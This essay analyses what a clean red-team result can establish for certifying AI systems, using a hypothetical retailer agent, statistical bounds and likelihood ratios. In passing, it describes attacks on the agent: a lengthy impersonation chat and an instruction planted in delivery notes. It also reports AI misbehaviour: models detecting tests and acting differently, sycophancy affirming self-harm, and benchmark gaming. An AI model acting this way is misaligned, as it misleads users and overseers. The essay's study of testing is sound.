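# Certifying AI systems as safe by testing: what a passed red-team exercise can and cannot establish

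## Certification, red teaming and what a pass is

Safety certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a named system meets stated requirements, and other people may rely on it. The practice is new for artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and insurers increasingly want such statements, and developers most often offer red teaming as evidence for them. In red teaming, people or programs attack a system to try to make it fail or cause harm, and report how far they got. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats red teaming as a pillar of modern AI risk assessment, but also records that human experts and attack algorithms can still consistently make the most advanced systems behave harmfully.

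In the simplest case, a red-team exercise ends in a pass, or clean result, when the testers find no failure bad enough to disqualify the system. If someone has set a pass mark, a pass means a score on the right side of it. Whether a certifying body can issue a certificate based on a pass depends on what the certificate claims and what the red team was looking for.

### What a certificate is

Two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, maintain a common vocabulary for testing and certification in all industries. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines certification as attestation by a third party. Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that an object has been shown to fulfil specified requirements. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the object. A supplier's attestation to its own product is called a declaration,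 even if the supplier brings in a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control. An AI developer that hires outside experts, controls their work and then announces a favourable result has therefore made a declaration.

A test report is one of three things that are easy to confuse with a certificate. It records what a laboratory measured on particular items, and the international standard for laboratories requires it to state that the results relate only to those items. One laboratory left this statement out because the serial number in its report already identified the sample. European Accreditation's *Question on Reporting* says that all test reports need the statement. A certificate can also cover units that no one has tested, for months into the future.

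An auditor gathers information, often about how an organisation works, and compares it with requirements set beforehand. An auditor at an AI company might confirm that red teaming took place, and that the findings reached someone with the power to delay a release, without attacking the model. A licence is a public authority's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A legislature can make a certificate a condition of a licence, but the certificate alone does not give that permission. ISO/IEC note that the assurance a certificate provides is not in itself a legal or contractual guarantee, so any force it has must come from a law, a contract or the habits of buyers.

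Under the ISO/IEC standard for bodies that certify products, which the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reproduces in a checklist, whoever decides on a certificate must have taken no part in the evaluation. The people who decide therefore rely on the testers' results, and they need grounds for moving from "the red team found nothing" to "this system meets the requirements".

Suppose a furniture retailer puts a customer-service agent on its website, meaning an AI system that uses tools and acts with little human oversight. The agent consists of a language model, the retailer's written instructions to the model, a filter that screens the model's replies, and an account on the company database. It uses the account to look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds. In March, an outside red team makes 300 attempts to get the agent to reveal or change other customers' records. None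 succeeds, and a certification body issues a certificate.

| Part of the certificate | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|
| Object | The agent as it stood in March: model version, instructions, filter, database permissions |
| Claim | The agent does not reveal or change any customer's records except at that customer's request |
| Criteria | No success in 300 attacks, under a scoring rule that the parties fixed beforehand |
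| Issuer | A certification body independent of the retailer and of the model's developer |
| Period of validity | Twelve months |
| Effect | The retailer's insurer lowers its premium |

Most of this has to be identifiable from the document itself. The USDA checklist requires the names of the issuer and client, the date, the scope, and an expiry date if there is one. Under the definition reprinted in *Scope of certification* by the European Union's railway agency (ERA), scope includes the product, the certification scheme and the standards applied, with their publication dates. A draft guide to certification schemes (ISO/IEC, 2025) recommends a clear description of the object and of the characteristics the requirements apply to. This is harder for the agent than for a product like a kettle, because adding one sentence to the retailer's instructions arguably makes the agent a different object.

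The claim in the second row of the table covers everything the agent will do for a year, but the criterion in the third row covers only 300 attempts in March.

### What red teaming is

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. American planners used the same colours for the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to attack classified computer systems. Red teaming has become widely used for AI only recently. In August 2023 thousands of people signed up at the hacker conference DEF CON to attack eight language models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tasks included getting a model to confidently state a wrong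 answer to a sum or reveal a fake credit card number.

By then the term was already being used loosely. A US presidential executive order of 2023 mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", without specifying who does the testing, for how long or against what. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six publicly documented exercises and the research literature, and found no agreement on purpose, target, method or what should happen afterwards. Some teams were hand-picked specialists with few limits on time. Others were paid crowdworkers with limited time, some of whom kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder kinds may have gone untested. Other exercises used language models to carry out the attacks. Only three of the six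 led to published examples of the harmful behaviour. Feffer and colleagues thought red teaming was useful, but concluded that presenting it as the answer to every concern about a model "verges on security theater".

The meaning of "red teaming" has not settled much since. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the term generically for adversarial testing, jailbreaking (writing inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and related methods. Majumdar and colleagues object that the practice has shrunk to hunting for flaws in models, and want red teams to question the whole project, including whether it needed AI at all. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define red teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. All three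 uses involve an organised attempt to make a system fail or cause harm in order to learn its weaknesses.

A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, the same for every system. This makes scores easier to compare but also lets the questions leak into training data. A red teamer, by contrast, can use what she learns from one failed attempt to design the next. The essay *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* summarises a recent pilot in which the US standards agency NIST kept the two methods separate. One protocol used prompts written in advance, a second had 51 red teamers try to break the applications' rules, and a third observed something like ordinary use. The two methods still overlap, because a good red team's discoveries often become benchmark questions later.

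Penetration testing is the older security practice in which authorised experts simulate a cyberattack on a computer system or network. A penetration tester working for the furniture retailer would try to break into the database server, while a red teamer would try to persuade the agent to open the database for her. The agent already has a legitimate account, so the harm can occur without a break-in.

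Red teams that count their attempts usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour under a stated scoring rule. If the team makes *n* attacks, and a judge *J* marks each response 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed, the rate is the sum of the marks divided by *n*. The judge may be a person, a keyword search, or another language model.

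Chouldechova and colleagues treat the attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only relative to a threat model, a description of the attacks being considered. Their threat model has three components: criteria for which responses are undesirable, a distribution over the harmful goals attackers might have, and the conditions under which attackers work, such as their knowledge and resources. The rate also depends on how repeated tries are counted. A team that tries each goal fifty times and counts a success if any try works will report a rate at least as high as a team that counts only first tries on the same system.

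### Three questions for a red team

Red teaming can test a model's capabilities, which Bengio and colleagues define as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, under specific conditions. Testers can assess these best with as few obstacles as possible, and Feffer and colleagues report that developers sometimes give experts a version without its safety guardrails. A clean result from such a test means that the testers could not get the dangerous performance even with the guardrails removed.

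Red teaming can also test whether a system's safeguards hold. A safeguard is a measure that stops the system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions, such as a trained habit of refusing or a filter on the output. The testers leave the safeguards on and act as hostile users. A pass means that these attackers did not get the model to do the harmful thing, though it may well be able to.

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a propensity, a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions. A system can act against those intentions even when no one is attacking it. For example, a customer might ask the retailer's agent to tidy up a duplicate order, and the agent might delete both orders and a neighbour's order too.

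Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete anything, the agent cannot delete records through that account, however weak its refusals are. If the account does have permission, the agent might resist every hostile customer and still mishandle an honest request. All 300 attempts in March were hostile, so they tested the safeguards. The certificate's claim that the agent does not reveal or change other people's records also covers accidents, on which the red team gathered almost no evidence.

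### From a pass to a certificate

Set the accidents aside, and take only the claim that attackers will not get at other people's records. To reach even that from the clean result, the certification body needs five premises:

1. The test would probably have found a serious flaw, had there been one.
2. The attacks that the red team tried stand for the attacks to come.
3. The system in use is the system that the red team tested.
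4. The system does not behave differently under test.
5. The score measures harm, and the line drawn marks acceptable risk.

Without the five premises, the test report shows only that 300 attempts in March produced no successes, which is true whatever the agent does in April. The premises hold to a greater or lesser degree, and a certifier need not be sure of any of them. But if one fails badly, the inference fails even if the other four hold. The result may then be a false certification, in which a system passes despite exceeding the acceptable risk.

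The first two premises resemble conditions that Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets for any safety evaluation. Kaur, who works at a security-testing company, asks for a test with the power to detect differences that matter, inputs that represent those in deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the test items, so that a pass doesn't merely show that the system has learned to pass. None of these conditions covers later changes to the system, so premise 3 must be stated separately.

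Premise 1 concerns the test's power to detect a flaw. An agent might give away a stranger's address if a caller keeps up a friendly conversation for forty messages and then claims to be the stranger's husband. A red team that had two weeks to get through 300 attempts, and so kept its conversations short, would report no failures whether or not the agent had this flaw. Kaur makes the general point that a harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method as well as the model, so changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

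More attempts, or longer ones, would help with that, but they would not support premise 2 if they all used the same channel. The March team attacked through the chat window. In June a thief orders a lamp and types an instruction to the agent into the delivery notes, where the agent reads it the next time it looks up the order. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the conditions of the attack have changed, so the March figure estimates a different quantity.

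Premise 3 can fail without an attacker doing anything. The model's developer retires the old version in May, and the retailer lets the agent merge customer accounts. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* warns that "the model" is rarely a specific enough description of what a team tested, since the relevant unit may include instructions, filters, user permissions, memory and tools. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) likewise calls for red teaming in cycles, especially after a structural revision of the application. Certification can in principle handle such changes through what ISO/IEC call surveillance, which means repeating the assessment to keep a statement valid. The issuer can also suspend or withdraw the statement, but somebody has to notice that the agent has changed and tell the issuer.

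Premise 4 is obvious for most certified products. A boiler responds to pressure the same way under inspection as it would in a cellar. But a language model may be able to tell from the text it receives that it is being tested. The retailer's practice database, for example, might hold forty customers who all live on the same street and all ordered on the same morning. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. An agent that recognises the practice database may be more careful there than with real customers, and the 300 clean attempts would then be evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

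The first of Premise 5's two halves concerns the score. Suppose the scoring program checks the database log and counts an attack as a success when another customer's record changes. If the agent types out a stranger's address in the chat, no record changes, so the attack scores zero. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that testers want to know about the real criteria for harm, and that the judge is only a stand-in for those criteria, often a poor one. Even a precise rule can measure the wrong thing. Their deliberately silly example is a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable, which anyone can apply without error but which has nothing to do with safety.

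A pass also depends on the threshold someone chose. Even with a perfect judge, the threshold of zero successes in 300 attempts could have been zero in 3,000, or two in 300. The insurer may accept the looser standard because it can spread a few claims across many policies. A customer whose violent former husband is looking for her new address was not consulted, and would want a stricter one.

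## Why finding a failure proves more than finding none

Suppose the red team makes one more attempt, its 301st, and the retailer's agent reads out a stranger's address. That one transcript disproves the claim that the agent never reveals other people's records, even if nobody knows how often the failure happens or why. The 300 clean attempts before it had not proved the claim, and 3,000 would not have proved it either. Testers can establish by trial that no input causes harm only if they try every input.

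Testers can't try every message a customer might send. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words, there are 10^80 possible twenty-word messages. Testers also can't assume that the messages they skipped resemble the ones they tried. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which harmful requests got past models' safety training after simple rewording, such as a change to the past tense.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote around 1970 that testing a program can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a machine that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at a few tens of microseconds each, checking them all would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that no one can have good grounds for trusting the multiplier without looking at how it is built.

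A reported failure needs checking too. At the 2023 DEF CON event, people submitted more than a thousand claimed failures for each of the 21 tasks. The judges accepted about half, according to Friedler, Singh and colleagues in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*. But a confirmed failure gives the developer something definite to work with. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) borrows from the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos the idea that security claims should develop through counterexamples. Given a counterexample, the retailer can repair its agent or narrow its claim to customers who have logged in.

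### The badness-ometer

In 2006 Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, used the term "badness-ometers" for products that fire a fixed set of attacks at a web application. The term appears in a passage from his book that CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, published as *Software Security*. The readings range from "deep trouble" to "who knows", and none of them means "secure". In an interview for ADTmag's *Security beyond the Badness-ometers* (2006), he advised "let's not celebrate because the badness-ometer read zero". A program that fails the tests has serious problems, but a pass shows only that it got through a handful of tests.

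Part of McGraw's complaint was that those particular products sent malformed input only through the channel that web browsers use, whereas real attackers take a program apart and work out how to make it misbehave. He thought much better of tests that start from knowledge of the target, and in *Is Penetration Testing a Good Idea?* (2005) he called penetration testing guided by a risk analysis "far superior" to a more random approach.

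*Beyond the Badness-ometer*, an article in Dr. Dobb's, described the power of penetration testing as limited, and a practitioner objected. Nash (2006), in *ddj*, a mailing-list thread about the article, conceded that testers can never try every attack, but argued that a skilled tester who keeps up with the latest methods covers the relevant ones quite well. McGraw (2006) replied in the same thread that he agreed for the most part, and noted that his book ranked penetration testing third among the practices it recommended. Neither thought that a pass proved security, but they differed a little over how much a good tester's pass was worth, and the logical argument alone cannot settle that question.

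McGraw's institute, BIML, now applies the same criticism to AI. Its *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) compares the field with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on penetration testing and one common type of memory bug. BIML also cites UC Berkeley researchers who found that an AI agent can get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks without completing a single task, so a high score on one of them shows very little.

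### What Herley concludes about safeguards

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), by Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, starts from the observation that a break-in shows a system to be insecure, but no observation can show a system to be secure. A secure system must also withstand future attacks, and there is no date after which attacks can be ruled out. A bank password that has lasted for years may not yet have faced an attacker able to break it.

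To refute a claim that "you must do X to be secure", a critic would have to produce a secure system that does not do X. Nobody can identify a secure system by observation, so nobody can produce this counterexample, whatever X is. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even that does not refute the rule that passwords must be longer.

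One successful attack can refute the claim that a safeguard is *enough*. New attacks therefore give people reasons to add safeguards, but no possible observation gives them a reason to remove one. Herley illustrates the result with the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and passwords of moderate strength would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which he equates to the first 1,362 places of pi.

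An AI certification scheme could grow in the same way. After each incident its owners might add another compulsory filter or monitor, and years without further incidents would not show that any of these measures was unnecessary. Operators would keep paying for all of them, without knowing which to keep if they could afford only half.

Weakening the claim to "X improves security" does not by itself make it testable. Passengers on a ship with lifeboats fare no better than those on a ship without them unless the ship sinks, so equal outcomes do not show that lifeboats are useless. Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which the safeguard should make a visible difference. If those conditions arise and no difference appears, the claim was wrong. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, he drew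 a comparison with physicists, who can readily describe the experiment that would convince them Newton was mistaken.

For the retailer, this would mean letting the same red team attack the agent with its output filter on and then off. If the team extracts as many addresses either way, the filter does not help against such attackers. CSET (2025) similarly suggests that exercises meant to test a model's guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version for comparison.

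Herley's argument also depends on the claim having no end date, but the retailer's certificate has one. Experience can confirm or refute the claim that "the agent will not reveal another customer's records in the next twelve months," provided someone would notice a leak. However, it can't confirm the claim until the twelve months are over and the certificate has expired.

### Does a pass show nothing?

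Several bodies that advise on AI warn against treating a passed red-team exercise as proof of safety. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". They add that bugs often escape red teams, particularly teams with limited access or resources. CSET recommends treating results as a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. It complains that people often read a promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. Friedler and colleagues, writing for the research institute Data & Society, say red teaming doesn't work when "it is meant to be a seal of approval". A red team can assess a system only on the tests it gives. At DEF CON, the organisers had fixed the tasks in advance, so the exercise could not find kinds of failure that nobody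 had foreseen.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, attached a similar caveat to version 0.5 of its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024. It said the tests had only "negative predictive power", meaning that a good score shows only that the tests found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. The phrase can mislead because in medicine, a test's negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who are healthy, and MLCommons was declining to give that kind of assurance. The benchmark's successor, AILuminate, released later that year, grades models from "Poor" to "Excellent", and a buyer could easily mistake the top grade for a certification of safety.

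These statements are all correct as warnings against treating a pass as proof, but a pass is still some evidence of safety. If failing a test is a reason to think worse of a system, passing it must be a reason to think at least slightly better of it. Suppose a crude scanner catches ten of every hundred unsafe programs and never raises a false alarm. A buyer runs it on a hundred unsafe programs and a hundred safe ones. Of the 190 that pass, 90 are unsafe, so a pass lowers the chance that a program is unsafe from 50 per cent to about 47. McGraw's "who knows" is still a fair description of a 47 per cent chance.

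The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of a result if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the system is acceptably safe. For a pass on the crude scanner it is 90 per cent divided by 100 per cent, or 0.9. Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a pass is more reassuring the closer its ratio is to zero. If "safe" means that the harm never happens, a safe system cannot produce a confirmed failure, so the ratio for a single confirmed failure is infinite. A pass would be equally conclusive only if its ratio were zero, which is impossible as long as an unsafe system has some chance of passing.

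An experiment from the 1990s shows how much the likelihood ratio can change with testing effort. According to the *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a computer assurance conference, researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden had students try to breach a computer system, and the times to a breach appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. Under that distribution, the chance that such a system survives one hour is e^(−1/4), or 78 per cent. If a safe system would always survive, an hour without a breach has a likelihood ratio of 0.78, which is weak evidence of safety. Forty hours without a breach would have a ratio of e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000.

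But this calculation holds only for flaws that those students could find at that rate. If the system has a flaw that none of them knows how to exploit, they won't find it however long they work, and the ratio stays at 1.

### Severe tests

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that we have evidence for a claim only if it has survived a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. The higher that probability, the more a pass supports the claim. Mayo does not measure support by likelihood ratios, partly because anyone can invent a hypothesis afterwards that fits the results perfectly. For a clean red-team result, though, both severity and likelihood ratios depend heavily on the probability that an unsafe system would have passed.

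A certifier can estimate that probability with a positive control, a system known to be flawed. Suppose the certification body prepares ten copies of the retailer's agent and plants a different flaw in each. One copy fails only with the forty-message caller described earlier. An employee who tests each copy for an hour finds one of the ten flaws. A team of experts, with six weeks and access to the agent's instructions, finds nine. Both then examine the real agent and report no flaws. If its possible flaws are like the planted ones, the employee's report has a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.9 and the experts' roughly 0.1. Someone who began with even odds would put the chance of a flaw at 47 per cent after the employee's report alone, and at 9 per cent after the experts' report alone.

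Ten copies are too few for a precise estimate. The bigger problem is that the certifier can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of, and the experts may be especially good at finding those.

Compiler testing provides a real example in which nobody had to plant bugs. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, and John Regehr's tool Csmith tests compilers with randomised techniques. *The HACMS program* recounts that in 2011 he reported 325 bugs in various C compilers. Every compiler he tested except CompCert had bugs in its middle end, the stage between reading the code and producing machine instructions. CompCert's developers had largely proved it correct mathematically, and Regehr's team found no bugs in its middle end after about six years of processor time. The other compilers acted as positive controls, showing that Csmith finds such bugs where they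 exist. Csmith also found bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, which showed that it could find bugs in CompCert too.

### Never, rarely, and less than before

How much a pass supports also depends on which of three claims the certificate makes.

A single failure disproves the claim "The agent cannot reveal another customer's records", but no number of passed tests can prove it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues judge in the Singapore Consensus (2026) that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The worst behaviour testers find is normally only a lower bound on the worst a system might do. The researchers cite a case from April 2025, in which OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed that its model GPT-4o flattered and agreed with users excessively, in some cases even affirming self-harm.

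A pass on this claim is more informative if the testers have removed the guardrails, as in a capability test, and have also given the model extra tools or slightly altered its weights. Even then, a pass supports only the narrower claim that people with these skills, tools and time could not get the agent to do it. If the retailer wants to say that the agent cannot do it at all, it would do better to remove the agent's permission to read other customers' records. Even a mathematical proof would leave some doubt because, as Herley notes, a proof of security must start from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do.

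"The agent rarely reveals another customer's records" is a statistical claim, so a single failure does not refute it, and clean trials can support it directly. The number of trials limits how low a rate they can support, and the trials must resemble the use that the claim covers. Bengio and colleagues mention a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still produced unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Very rare harms are also hard to study. Herley calculates that if an attack catches one user in a million each year, showing that a countermeasure works would probably take millions of users and several years.

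A low failure rate also offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the input. If one message in a million makes the agent give up an address, honest customers may never send it, but a thief who discovers it can send it every day and share it with other thieves.

"The agent reveals records less often than last year's version" is the easiest of the three claims to test. The same team attacks both versions with the same time, tools and scoring rule. If the old agent reveals records in 30 of 300 attempts and the new one in none, the team has good evidence of improvement against attacks of that kind. The old agent is also a positive control, since its failures show that the attacks can work. Herley would accept this claim as testable because the team could have found no difference. The result does not establish that the new version is safe enough, and it is weaker evidence of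 improvement if the developer trained the new version on the attacks that broke the old one.

When both versions pass, testers cannot rank them. They then need attacks strong enough to break at least one version, or a finer measure than the number of successful attacks. If both versions eventually fail, CSET suggests comparing the prompts that got past each version's guardrails by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another.

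## How much a clean result is worth in numbers

A certifier who wants to state that the retailer's agent rarely reveals other people's records has to say how rarely. Suppose that every attack on the agent succeeds with the same probability *p*, and that the attacks are independent, so the outcome of one makes no difference to the next. The chance that all *n* attacks fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

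(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reading about an operation with no complications so far. Eypasch and colleagues apply the rule to samples of more than 30. For the retailer's agent, 300 clean attempts give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate.

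AdvBench, a public benchmark, contains 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all of them, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. For a model that handles a million exchanges a day resembling the test, that result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 5,700 harmful responses a day.

The bound means that a model with a true rate above 0.57 per cent would have come through 520 trials clean less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 0.57 per cent. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a view of which rates were likely before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results. For 520 clean trials, a prior that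 treats all rates as equally likely puts the 95 per cent limit at 0.57 per cent, while another common prior, which favours rates near zero and near one, puts it at about 0.37 per cent. They recommend using what is already known about the case, because it is "better to be candid than conservative".

The bound is also too pessimistic to be a good best guess, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds makes the pessimism worse. Suppose the retailer tests for three different harms, with 300 attempts each, and sees none of them. Adding the three 1 per cent bounds gives 3 per cent for all the harms together. But an agent whose three rates added up to 3 per cent would have got through all 900 attempts without a failure only about once in 8,000 times. The proper 95 per cent bound on the total is still 1 per cent.

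### How far a clean result should move opinion

Kaur, in her preprint of July 2026, works out the likelihood ratio of a clean result. Let *p_u* be the rate at which an unsafe system produces harm, and *p_s* the rate at which an acceptably safe one does. For *n* independent trials without a failure, the ratio is

[(1 − *p_u*)/(1 − *p_s*)]^*n*

In her paper, Kaur calls the mathematics elementary, so a reader can check the results with a calculator. She does not claim it is new, but she contributes by applying the formula to developers' claims.

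If an unsafe system produces harm once in a thousand responses and an acceptable one half as often, a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely from the unsafe system as from the acceptable one. That result would lower a 50 per cent chance that the system is unsafe to about 43 per cent. If the unsafe rate is one in a hundred and the acceptable rate is still half of that, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance falls from 50 per cent to about 7.

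Kaur also gives the probability that an unsafe system passes, (1 − *p*)^*n*, which she calls the false-certification probability. The table shows some of her values, with a column added for the retailer's 300 attempts.

| True harm rate | 300 trials | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
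| 1 in 10,000 | 97.0% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. If harm occurs once in a hundred responses, most of the suites are big enough, since 299 trials keep the false-certification probability below 5 per cent. If it occurs once in a thousand, the same standard requires 2,995 trials, more than any of the suites provides, and if once in a hundred thousand, almost 300,000. Kaur assumed these harm rates because developers have published few measured ones. Her comparison depends only on the size of each suite and does not rank their quality.

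These percentages are the chance that a bad system passes, which may be very different from the chance that a passing system is bad. Suppose that 1 per cent of the agents submitted for certification have a harm rate of one in a thousand, and the rest are harmless. Only 0.6 per cent of the agents that pass 520 trials without causing harm would be bad. If 90 per cent of the submitted agents were bad, the figure would be 84 per cent.

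Comparing two systems takes more trials than bounding one system's rate of harm. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new model produces harm half as often as an old one with a rate of 1 per cent. With 520 prompts the chance is under 23 per cent. The retailer's comparison with last year's agent worked only because the old agent failed so often.

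### The choice of the safe rate

Kaur's ratio of 0.77 depends on what she counts as acceptable. She compares the unsafe system with one that is half as harmful, because she says a 50 per cent reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If she compared it with a harmless system instead, *p_s* would be zero and the ratio for 520 clean trials would fall to 0.59. This equals the false-certification probability in the table, because a harmless system always passes.

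A clean result can reasonably be used to compare an unsafe system either with one that fails at an acceptable rate or with one that never fails. A regulator who would accept one harmful response in two thousand, but not one in a thousand, needs the test to separate two systems that both usually pass it. A regulator who accepts nothing above zero learns more from a clean result, though still not much. Kaur's approximation for the number of trials needed is −ln τ / [*p_u*(1 − *r*)], where τ is the likelihood ratio the certifier wants to reach, *p_u* is the unsafe rate, and *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe one. (How the harm from errors should determine τ is part of the debate over pass marks.) Lowering *r* from a half to zero halves the number. To reach a ratio of 0.1 against an unsafe rate of 1 per cent, a tester needs 458 trials if *r* is a half and 230 if it is zero. For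 an unsafe rate of one in a hundred thousand, the figures are about 460,000 and 230,000, both far larger than current benchmarks.

Kaur therefore argues that people should stop asking for larger benchmarks to test for very rare harms. If no one can run more than 100,000 independent trials, then at *r* = 0.5 a clean result cannot halve the odds that a system is dangerous if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. She does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well.

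Testers can sometimes get around this limit by counting a more common event. For example, the scoring rule could also count every time the agent looks up a stranger's record, even if the filter then blocks the reply. This would raise the measured rate and make 300 trials more informative, but only about lookups. The certifier would still need separate evidence of how often the filter fails to block the reply.

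### When no failures outweigh one failure

If even an acceptable system sometimes fails, a single failure no longer proves that a system is unsafe, and a clean run can be stronger evidence than one failure. The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in *n* trials is (*p_u*/*p_s*) × [(1 − *p_u*)/(1 − *p_s*)]^(*n* − 1). With 520 trials and an acceptable failure rate half the unsafe one, the two results compare as follows.

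| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | Ratio for no failures | Ratio for one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

At an unsafe rate of 0.1 per cent, one failure multiplies the odds of danger by 1.54, while a clean run divides them by only 1.3. At 0.2 per cent the order reverses, because an unsafe system would have produced a failure about once in 520 trials and its absence is a mild surprise. Kaur puts the crossing point at approximately

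ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)]

For 520 trials and *r* = 0.5, this is 0.133 per cent. With 100,000 trials it drops to about 7 in a million, so larger tests extend the range in which a clean result is the more informative outcome.

Kaur presents this as a correction to critics who think benchmarks are nearly worthless. Her example is an unsafe rate of 1 per cent, at which a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. But both ratios in the first row of the table are below 1. An unsafe system would have failed about five times in 520 trials, and an acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure is also evidence of safety. Kaur's own formula implies that the two results point in opposite directions only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27 per cent. One failure therefore counts against the system, and a clean result counts more strongly in its favour, only in the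 narrow band from 0.133 to 0.27 per cent.

The crossing point also depends on how often an acceptable system fails. If it fails a tenth as often as an unsafe one, the crossing point rises to about 0.25 per cent, and it rises without limit as the acceptable rate approaches zero. At an acceptable rate of zero, one confirmed failure is again conclusive. Kaur treats separately the question of whether the system is capable of the harm at all. A reproduced failure can show that it is, apart from the risk of a false alarm, but a clean result is little evidence either way if the harm is rare.

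### How many trials there really were

All these figures assume independent trials, but test sets often contain families of prompts made by filling in one template or rewording one request. If the agent refuses one prompt in a family, it will probably refuse the others, so the later ones add little evidence.

The usual correction, which comes from survey research, divides the nominal number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how strongly results within a family go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Suppose the March team wrote twelve basic attacks and twenty-five variants of each. Even with a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the 300 attempts are worth about 88 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 3.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If the variants always succeeded or failed together,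 the 300 attempts would be worth only twelve. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into formulas for independent trials is only a rough method, and prefers models that represent the dependence directly. Any positive correlation makes an unsafe system more likely to pass.

Kaur's example from practice is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, published in 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and judged its response more harmful than a fixed refusal for four of them. Assuming the prompts are independent, Kaur calculates a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. In one of the four cases, about half the responses were. Users receive individual responses, and the published figures are not enough to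 calculate the rate per response.

### Skilled red teams

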